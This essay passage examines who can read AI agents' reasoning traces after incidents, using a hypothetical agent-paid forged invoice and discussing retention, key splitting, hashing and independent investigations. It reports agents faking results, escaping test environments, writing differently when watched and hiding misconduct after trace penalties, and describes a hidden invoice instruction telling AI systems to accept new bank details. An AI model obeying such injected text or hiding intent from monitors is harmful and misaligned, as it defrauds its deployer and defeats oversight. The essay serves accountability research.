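The furniture maker gave the agent its task and lost the money. It also paid for the reasoning, because providers bill for reasoning tokens. Without the trace, it may not know whether to change its approval rules, its invoice checks or its provider.

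The provider can reply that the furniture maker agreed to the terms. The furniture maker could have run an open-weight model and read every trace, but it chose a stronger or more convenient model knowing it would not see the reasoning. That reply is fair to a customer who is merely curious, but it is less convincing after a loss, because no customer can tell beforehand which traces will matter, and a small company can't negotiate the terms.

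*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* recommends that businesses using AI in critical applications routinely get full traces. The fraudulent accounts are a strong reason not to offer full traces to everyone who signs up. The furniture maker could manage with only the readable text of its two blocks and any earlier reasoning they depend on. In return, it would promise not to train a model on that material or pass it on.

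The accounts clerk is in a more awkward position because only his employer can ask the provider for the trace. His employer may blame him for the payment, and the trace might show that his instruction had nothing to do with it. But an employer that would rather blame a clerk than its own procedures has no reason to ask. Giving the clerk direct access, however, could reveal information about colleagues, or rules for detecting fraud that most staff shouldn't know.

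He needs someone to preserve the record and someone to tell him reliably whether the agent paid because of what he typed, with the passage that supports the answer. A neutral reader could give him that answer, so he doesn't need to read the whole record. When someone uses an agent at home, the user and the deployer are the same person, so no one else has to consent, but that person is also the least likely to have saved anything.

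### People outside the contract

The unpaid timber supplier never agreed to the provider's terms and couldn't have chosen a model with readable traces. That gives people like the supplier a better moral claim to read the record than the deployer has. They also have the least information. Even Hugging Face couldn't tell at first whose agents had attacked it.

Yet the supplier may not need the trace. The furniture maker normally still owes the money, whatever its agent's reasoning, so the supplier mainly needs to know that its customer paid someone else and whom to contact. The agent's reasoning matters only if the furniture maker refuses to pay and argues, for example, that the fraudster got in through the supplier's hacked email account.

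A rejected job applicant's whole complaint may depend on why the agent rejected her. She has a strong case if the agent wrote that she would probably have children soon, but she may have none if it wrote that she lacked a required licence.

If anyone who alleged harm had a right to read traces, that right would be easy to abuse. A rival could claim an injury to read how the furniture maker chooses its suppliers. The applicant's trace may also compare her with other candidates, who have their own right to privacy. To answer her question while disclosing as little as possible, a neutral reader could tell her whether the agent considered her age, sex or family, and give her the relevant passage with the other candidates' details removed. If she disputes the answer, a judge could look at the rest.

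### Auditors and regulators

An auditor can look for trouble before anyone has complained. Suppose the furniture maker's accountants list all orders between €600 and €650, just under the limit for a manager's approval. They would find the 390 boxes at €638.63, along with other, innocent orders. They could tell which were which by reading the traces for those few orders, without reading the thousands of others.

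Auditors of AI companies want much more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for evaluators to have access equivalent to an employee's. It argues that tests of a finished model shortly before its release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks also come from models that a company uses internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

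Apollo would benefit from this, since it does such evaluations, but its point about timing is sound. The more serious objection is that an auditor who spends months inside a company at its invitation may come to share its point of view. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Those conditions address financial ties better than they address an evaluator's wish to be invited back.

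Regulators can compare incidents at several companies, which no customer can do. They can also compel answers and usually have a duty to keep them confidential. In practice, they may have to rely on whatever the company decides to write down. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and now Illinois don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence to keep. The Illinois law does add an annual independent audit.

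The best reason to withhold traces from a regulator is the fear of surveillance. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and politics, and the traces repeat these details. A government office that could read any trace at any time would have a detailed view of millions of private lives. This objection applies much less to a demand for the traces from one reported incident.

For most purposes, a regulator would need only the incident's traces and a random sample of related traces. It needs the sample to check the company's selection, which may be incomplete even if nobody means to mislead, as OpenAI's first selection was after the Hugging Face attack.

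### METR's proposal for independent investigations

Independent investigators have the broadest claim, because they want to know how the behaviour arose and whether it will happen again. On July 28, 2026, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed how such investigations should work, which The Decoder summarises in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. AI companies would log incidents in which agents act against people's intentions and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had documented 44 such incidents by May, ranging from faked results to escapes from test environments, so it didn't regard the Hugging Face incident as isolated.

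METR wants investigators to answer questions about both the conduct and its cause. The questions about conduct are which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The questions about cause are whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedy would remove the cause or only the symptom.

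To answer them, investigators would need to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original environments to reconstruct what happened
- interview the company's staff
- search the training data with AI classifiers, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR proposes starting with narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

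Only one item on the list is about reading the record. The investigators at OpenAI could report in detail what the agents were thinking, but not what had made them think it, because they couldn't run the main model or examine its training. For the furniture maker's invoice, by contrast, the record and some reruns would probably be enough.

A developer can object that METR is asking for its most valuable secrets. METR itself classifies information about training as more sensitive than hidden traces, which partly supports the objection. Too few people can do the work, and some of them may later join a competitor. These are good reasons to choose investigators carefully, bind them to confidentiality and save the deepest access for incidents that warrant it. They don't justify having the developer investigate alone, because the company that may have caused the accident would then be the only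 one judging its cause.

### The public

Most people have reason to want evidence about whether widely used AI systems are safe, even if they have no reason to read the trace of a furniture maker's invoice. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Cotra was one of the three investigators at OpenAI but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

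Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn from each other's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for legal and competitive reasons. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could join the debate about safety standards. Everyone could also judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, outsiders can't tell the rigorous evaluators from the friendly ones, so a company could hire a friendly one.

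Readers of the Hugging Face report got only a small selection of excerpts and paraphrases, so although they can check whether the conclusions follow from the excerpts, they can't check whether the excerpts are representative. Cotra acknowledges that redactions and limited staff make full transparency impossible, but is too generous in thinking that the report came fairly close and that a careful reader can therefore interpret the events about as well as its authors.

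Her argument is still good, and it doesn't require publishing whole traces. The public could judge an investigation reasonably well from its findings, its methods, excerpts with an explanation of how the investigators chose them, and a statement of what the company removed. Publishing traces in bulk would add little for most readers. It would also expose private data, help competitors, and put developers under the pressure that OpenAI feared in 2024.

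### The case for voluntary disclosure

Companies already give outside reviewers access to non-public material without a law that requires it, and the terms are improving. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review or cut any part of it, but did neither. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published sixteen days later, Anthropic also supplied extensive other non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but Anthropic also let it publish the probably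 unwelcome conclusion that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. It had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Also in October, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents after attacking it for three weeks.

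Supporters of the voluntary approach can argue that no statute would have produced this. A legislature has to list what a company must hand over, and it would probably miss many of the things an evaluator finds by talking to staff. A company under legal compulsion will let its lawyers answer, and they will hand over only what the law demands. The company may also store less. Anthropic adds that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, and that evaluators with deep access can give the public a reasoned account instead.

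These are good arguments for letting willing companies go beyond a legal minimum. They are weaker arguments against having a minimum, because voluntary access requires the company's consent even when it has the most to hide. These arrangements also all concern the safety of a company's models in general, and none gives a customer, a clerk or a rejected applicant a way to get a single trace read. A provider has good reasons to impress METR, whose judgement affects its reputation and perhaps its regulation, but few reasons to have an engineer investigate a furniture maker's €9,000 loss.

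### Is a model like a pilot?

Aviation rules restrict the use of cockpit recordings partly so that pilots will keep speaking freely. An AI provider might ask for the same protection for its reasoning traces, so that investigators could read them to prevent further accidents but nobody could use them in a lawsuit.

A pilot who fears that a prosecutor may hear the recording can decide to say less. The comparison fails for a model, which has no licence or savings to lose. The trace behind the forged invoice will contain the same words whether or not a judge later reads it. Some models do write differently when told in the prompt that a monitor is present, but an investigator can check the prompt for that text.

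Disclosure can hurt the developer, which also controls how its next model learns to write. If it keeps losing lawsuits because of reasoning traces, it can train its models to leave out the kind of sentence that was used against it. OpenAI's experiment with penalizing stated intentions showed that such training can hide misconduct without stopping it. So although disclosure can't damage the record of a past event, it may make later records less reliable.

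A legislature could respond by limiting how people may use traces. If no court could see them, developers would have less reason to clean them up. But the rejected applicant would lose what may be her only evidence of discrimination, for the sake of better records in other people's cases. The rule also might not work, because developers would still want tidy traces for other reasons, for example to avoid bad publicity or upsetting customers who read them.

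A rule could instead forbid developers to penalise a model for what it admits in its trace, and require them to disclose any training that directly affects the trace. Aviation has no equivalent, because nobody can inspect a pilot's reasons for keeping quiet. Training leaves code, scoring rules and data, which an inspector with the access that METR proposes could examine. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo sketch ways to verify compliance and recommend that developers publish monitorability tests for each model. A sharp drop in scores from one model to the next would at least give an inspector a reason to ask questions, although a more capable model may score worse without any improper training.

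A rule against training on reasoning traces would need careful drafting. A complete ban would forbid some training that makes traces more informative, and it would not cover training on the answers, which can change the traces by accident. Deployers could also get around the ban by instructing the model not to mention certain things.

The most worrying way to avoid disclosure is to build a model that doesn't reason in readable language. Delaney and colleagues call this a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if developers kept to readable reasoning, but a developer that does so may lose to a competitor that finds something cheaper. Evidence law could make this worse. If developers can lose lawsuits because of readable traces but not because of unreadable reasoning, the more transparent developer runs the greater legal risk. Courts could reduce the advantage of unreadable reasoning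 by treating a company that relies on it no better than one with a damaging trace, perhaps by presuming a defect, as the EU's Product Liability Directive does when a defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered.

On balance, the comparison with pilots favours limits on training over limits on use, because training is what would spoil the record, and an inspector has some chance of detecting it. The judge's power under the aviation rule to admit a recording under seal still seems worth copying. A court could admit a trace in the same way, so that the applicant could prove her case without giving the developer a reason to fear bad publicity.

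## How could retrieval be arranged in practice?

In finance, healthcare and aviation, someone outside the organisation that made a record can usually read it after something goes wrong, but under AI providers' default terms, nobody outside the provider can read a closed model's reasoning trace. The table compares those terms with the US rules for brokers, hospitals and airlines.

| | Finance | Healthcare | Aviation | AI providers' defaults |
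|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention period | Three or six years for most records | Mostly set by state law; AI scribe transcripts may last 14 to 90 days | Latest 2 or 25 hours of cockpit sound; after an accident, until investigators release it | Often 30 days |
| Readable by someone other than the maker? | Yes, by regulators on request | Yes, patients can get their medical record | Yes, airlines must keep what investigators need to decode the data | Prompts and answers, but not the trace |
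| Custody | Broker, or a storage company that has promised access | Hospital | Airline, then the safety investigator | Provider has the key; deployer may have encrypted blocks |
| First reader after a loss | Broker | Hospital | Safety investigator | Provider, if anyone |
| Limits on reuse | Few in the record-keeping rule | Privacy law; privilege for safety analysis | No public release of audio; strict conditions for use in court | Privacy law and the provider's own terms |
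| Penalty for loss | Fines, even without other misconduct | Court sanctions; sometimes punitive damages for deliberate destruction | Knowingly withholding a recorder is a crime | None until a duty to preserve begins |

The 30-day period is a problem mainly because AI agents can cause losses that surface as slowly as financial fraud. A cockpit recorder keeps far less than 30 days of sound, but this is normally enough because a crash is obvious and the airline must preserve the recording at once. A forged invoice, by contrast, can go unnoticed for weeks. *AI System Documentation*, from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, suggests the retention rules of the SEC and the tax authority as reference points for AI records.

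A larger gap is that most major providers return the trace in a form that the customer's software stores but can't read, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). There is also no standard way for a provider to disclose evidence to outside investigators. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) points this out and describes a hypothetical AI assistant at a financial advice firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can examine its prompts and logs, and the provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. A regulator may have only what the assistant told clients, so its conclusions would be the least certain.

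Like brokers and hospitals, AI providers are the first to read their own records. Only aviation takes the record away from the organisation involved. But a provider that misdescribes a trace nobody else can open takes much less risk than a broker that misdescribes a file, because the broker's regulator can open the same file.

### What the proposals would keep

The idea of a flight recorder for AI is older than today's language models. *The case for an ethical black box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposed that every robot carry a device that continuously records its sensor data and internal status. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) proposed also recording the robot's movements and its AI's high-level decisions. The robot's operator would normally hold the box, since it is part of the robot or connected to it. The box overwrites its oldest data when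 its memory is full.

The 2020 paper tests the idea on an invented accident. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her care robot doesn't raise the alarm. The box contains no record of the fall, but it shows faulty sensor readings and a failing connection to the home's network. It also shows that the robot had asked aloud for help with the connection, which Rose probably didn't understand. The investigators can explain the faulty readings only with testimony from a cleaner, who had been wiping the robot with disinfectant every week. The paper asks who should investigate a real accident of this kind. That question matters for custody because a box held by the operator is of little use to outsiders unless someone has the authority to open it.

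A draft standard for the box, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022), has an optional field for the robot's decision and the reason for it. Each operational record needs to include little beyond the time, the record's size and a checksum for detecting errors, so a robot could comply and still leave investigators with almost nothing. The standard does require the box to name a responsible person and give contact details. Similar information would have been useful to Hugging Face when it didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

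Ezell and colleagues propose a much fuller list of records for AI agents. Besides the prompts, traces and actions, it includes a log of changes to each model version, an account of how the agent gained access to each tool, and the tool's state before, during and after use (for example, the contents of a shopping cart). Developers and deployers would hold these records and give them to investigators on request. They would keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needed more time. They could also keep logs for longer when an agent, like the furniture maker's, makes purchases or helps with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem.

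*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to set out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. It proposes saving all the reasoning tokens, as much as possible of the text in the model's context, every change to the agent's memory, and the identity the agent used for each tool call. The company would keep this full log but disclose only part of it in an incident report. Otherwise, an attacker might target a system just to force its secrets into the report. The paper also warns that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a gradual attack.

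Two recent designs differ on whether to keep the trace. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) propose keeping the traces of programming agents. They work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing code. Each session's log would go into a registry that the agent can't reach, and a signed statement would link the log to the resulting code and name an accountable person. They assume that the agent's software records the trace in full, but with closed models the software often receives it only in encrypted form, as McCanna found in his saved Claude Code sessions.

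In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a recorder that deliberately leaves out the reasoning trace. They argue that traces vary between models, raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be something customers are contractually forbidden to log. The operator would instead keep an encrypted record of the action the model proposed, the rules that checked it, any human approval, and the result. For the forged invoice, this would be an excellent account of what the agent did, but the furniture maker would still have to infer why.

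### Keeping the record intact

The simplest arrangement is for the deployer to keep its own logs. It can choose a retention period that suits its risks and search the logs without anyone's permission. But it can also edit or delete embarrassing entries, and it can't read a closed model's trace. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that Article 21(2) of the EU AI Act lets authorities request a high-risk system's logs from its provider only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Authorities may therefore be unable to use this power to get logs that only the deployer holds.

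In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) compares an agent's own log to a logbook written by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because others build it, seal it and control who opens it. He proposes adding a security chip that certifies which software and model version were running when the agent acted. In a small test with an emulated chip, the checking program detected when he changed the value representing the model. Such a chip could help an investigator confirm which version to rerun, but it wouldn't show that the log was complete. For a closed model, the chip would have to be in the provider's computers.

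An incident hold suspends the deletion of records after something goes wrong. The Linux Foundation's proposed Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, specifies nine categories of evidence to preserve after a reportable event, including prompts, execution traces and human approvals, according to TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*. A hold costs little because the company stores only a few records for long. But it can't recover records the company has already deleted, and it starts only after someone decides that a reportable event has occurred.

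That decision can be difficult even after a famous incident. LawAI, a legal research organisation, finds it far from clear that the attack on Hugging Face triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. A complaint from a customer or an injured outsider would be a simpler trigger for a hold, although some people might complain just to stop a company from deleting data.

Publishing a hash of a record makes later tampering detectable. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different hash. If the furniture maker published the hash of its record on the day of the payment, any later change to the record would almost certainly produce a mismatch. The hash doesn't contain the text, but anyone can hash likely guesses and compare the results. If a record is short or predictable, the company should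 add a long random number to it before hashing and keep that number private.

Bindschaedler and colleagues include in each log entry the hash of the entry before it. Their system combines every 100 entries into a single 32-byte value and publishes it on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. In tests on simulated logs, the system detected every edit, deletion and change of order. Chaining alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The researchers estimate that publishing the values for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network.

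*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds regulators converging on automatic, tamper-evident audit trails, although the EU's Article 12 doesn't prescribe any cryptographic method. A company can publish the hash of an encrypted reasoning block and prove years later that the block is unchanged, even if nobody can open it. But a hash can't restore a lost file or reveal an action that the agent's software never logged, and it gives no assurance about entries written after an intruder has taken over the computer.

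### Dividing control of the key

If each customer's traces had a separate key, the provider could open or release one customer's records without exposing anyone else's. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive a separate key for each log entry from a key for the whole batch. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand would get three keys and couldn't use them to work out the rest. This protection disappears if a court orders the company to hand over the batch key. Whoever holds a separate key can also still lose it, destroy it or refuse to use it. If the furniture maker had the only key, its unpaid timber supplier would depend on the furniture maker's goodwill to see the traces.

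A third-party custodian could keep the record, the key or both. NASA's reporting programme for US aviation shows why neutrality is valuable. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot recalls being willing to report a problem because NASA had no power to punish anyone and no commercial interest in the outcome. A custodian of AI records would similarly need to be independent of both the provider and the deployer. Even then, it could keep only what they sent it, and holding many companies' records and keys would make it an attractive target for thieves.

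The parties can split the key so that they don't have to trust any one of them with it. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, three parties each get a number called a share, and any two can combine their shares to recover the key.

Let the secret key be 7. All the arithmetic is modulo 11, which means that after each calculation only the remainder from division by 11 counts, so 13 becomes 2. The person setting up the system picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

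f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11).

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. The shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3.

| Who might hold it | x | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 1 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| Furniture maker | 2 | 7 + 6 = 13 | 2 |
| Independent custodian | 3 | 7 + 9 = 16 | 5 |

Suppose the provider and the furniture maker combine their shares. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8. Modulo 11, −8 is the same as 3, so the slope is 3. To find the secret, which is the line's value at x = 0, they subtract the slope from the value at x = 1 and get 10 − 3 = 7.

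One share alone reveals nothing. The provider knows that the line has the value 10 at x = 1, but a line through that point could start from any number between 0 and 10. For example, the secret could be 4 with a slope of 6, or 9 with a slope of 1.

The provider and the furniture maker could open the record by agreement. If the provider refused or had gone out of business, the furniture maker and the custodian could open it. If the furniture maker wanted to hide the record from its timber supplier, the provider and the custodian could open it under a court order.

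The key to a stored record can be split among three holders so that any two can open the record together. Two holders could do this without a good reason, though, and if two lost their shares, nobody could open the record. Whoever puts the key together can keep a copy, so each record should have its own key. Splitting the key protects only the stored record, since the provider's servers still handle the reasoning as readable text while the model is writing it.

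*TRUST* (2026) proposes dividing the trace as well. Each step of the reasoning would have its own key, and an auditor would get keys only to the assigned step and the steps that lead directly to it. No single auditor could then copy the provider's reasoning, but an auditor might miss a problem visible only in the whole trace. In the order for 390 boxes, the price, the approval limit and the manager's absence looked suspicious only when seen together.

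### Controlling who reads it

In a supervised reading room, investigators read the record on site and leave without a copy. The investigators who visited OpenAI worked roughly this way, as did the expert in New Jersey who watched a screen while hospital staff controlled the mouse. The host can track what visitors open, and visitors can't easily take away enough text to train a model. But the host may choose what is in the room, and visitors can remember what they read. For a €9,000 loss, the parties would probably need remote access to avoid travel costs, and a remote reader could photograph the screen.

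A reading room also doesn't settle what visitors may say afterwards. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to embed independent evaluators in AI companies with an employee's access and a right to publish. With such a right, the investigators at OpenAI could have published more than thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, but they would still have needed an invitation to get in. Similarly, the EU's panel of independent scientific experts can warn the AI Office about a dangerous model, but only the Commission can compel a company to give access.

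A judge can also read a disputed trace in private and decide how much of it the parties may see, as US judges do with cockpit recordings. In the rejected job applicant's case, this would protect the other candidates' privacy, but she couldn't argue about passages she hadn't seen. A judge without technical help might not notice that a tool result was missing. Private review requires a lawsuit, which could easily cost more than the furniture maker lost.

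### Six years of traces

Storing the text is cheap. Suppose the furniture maker grows into a large company whose agents write 10 million tokens of reasoning a day. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 40 megabytes a day. Over six years, the longest period that brokers must keep most of their records, it comes to

40 MB × 365 × 6 = 87,600 MB, or about 88 GB.

That would fit on a cheap memory stick, although backups, an index and access controls would add to the cost.

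Reading all of it would be much harder. Ten million tokens are roughly 7.5 million words, which would take one person 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. The company would need more than 60 full-time readers to keep up. AI systems can read faster, but METR's investigators spent about $300 per transcript on them, and the results still needed checking. A company would therefore store everything but hope to read very little of it, and would need to label each trace with its task, time and payment.

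The most serious risk is a breach. A thief who broke in after six years could copy 73 times as much reasoning as one who broke into a company that deletes its traces after 30 days, including past suppliers' bank details and guesses about former employees. Encryption with a split key would reduce this risk, since the thief would also need two shares of the key. The company could reduce it further by keeping only the traces of payments and other consequential actions for six years.

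### The forged invoice on day 45

The provider deletes its own copy of the record after 30 days, but the furniture maker doesn't discover the fraud until 45 days after the payment. How much of the record is left by then depends on what the companies arranged beforehand.

| | Provider's copy only | Deployer keeps encrypted blocks; hold from day 45 | Six-year archive with a split key and a published hash |
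|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and action log | Only if the furniture maker saved them | Only if the furniture maker saved them | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | No | Yes, in two encrypted blocks | Yes, encrypted |
| Who can open the trace | Nobody | Provider, if it still has the key | Any two of the provider, the furniture maker and the custodian |
| Protection against later changes | Not applicable | The provider's server rejects altered blocks | The hash reveals changes to any part of the record |

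The hold comes too late to save the provider's copy, which disappeared 15 days earlier. It is useful only because the furniture maker kept the blocks and the provider must now preserve the key. The archive requires the provider's cooperation from the start because the provider's server has to encrypt the trace under the split key.

Suppose the companies chose the archive. On day 50, the furniture maker and the custodian combine their shares, and a reader at the custodian checks the hash and opens the trace. It mentions the matching order and the amount, but not the account number. The reader also finds a hidden instruction in the invoice for AI systems to accept the new bank details.

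The hidden text looks like the cause, so the reader tests it. The agent pays the invoice in 92 of 100 reruns with the text and in 91 of 100 without it. By the formula used earlier, the text may account for as little as (92 − 91) / 92, or about 1%, of the payments, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The reader then adds an instruction to compare the account number with the supplier's file, and the agent pays in only 4 of 100 reruns.

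The furniture maker had never told its agent to make that comparison. The company adds that instruction, sets up ordinary software to block payments to unfamiliar accounts, and pays the timber supplier. Its claim against the provider now looks weak, so a record may hurt the case of the company that requests it.

With saved prompts and tool results, the furniture maker could have run the same tests under any of the three arrangements. The trace helped mainly by showing which checks the agent had written down. But it might have included the sentence "The account number is new, but the clerk wants this paid today." If the trace had been deleted on day 30, the clerk could not have shown that it contained no such sentence.
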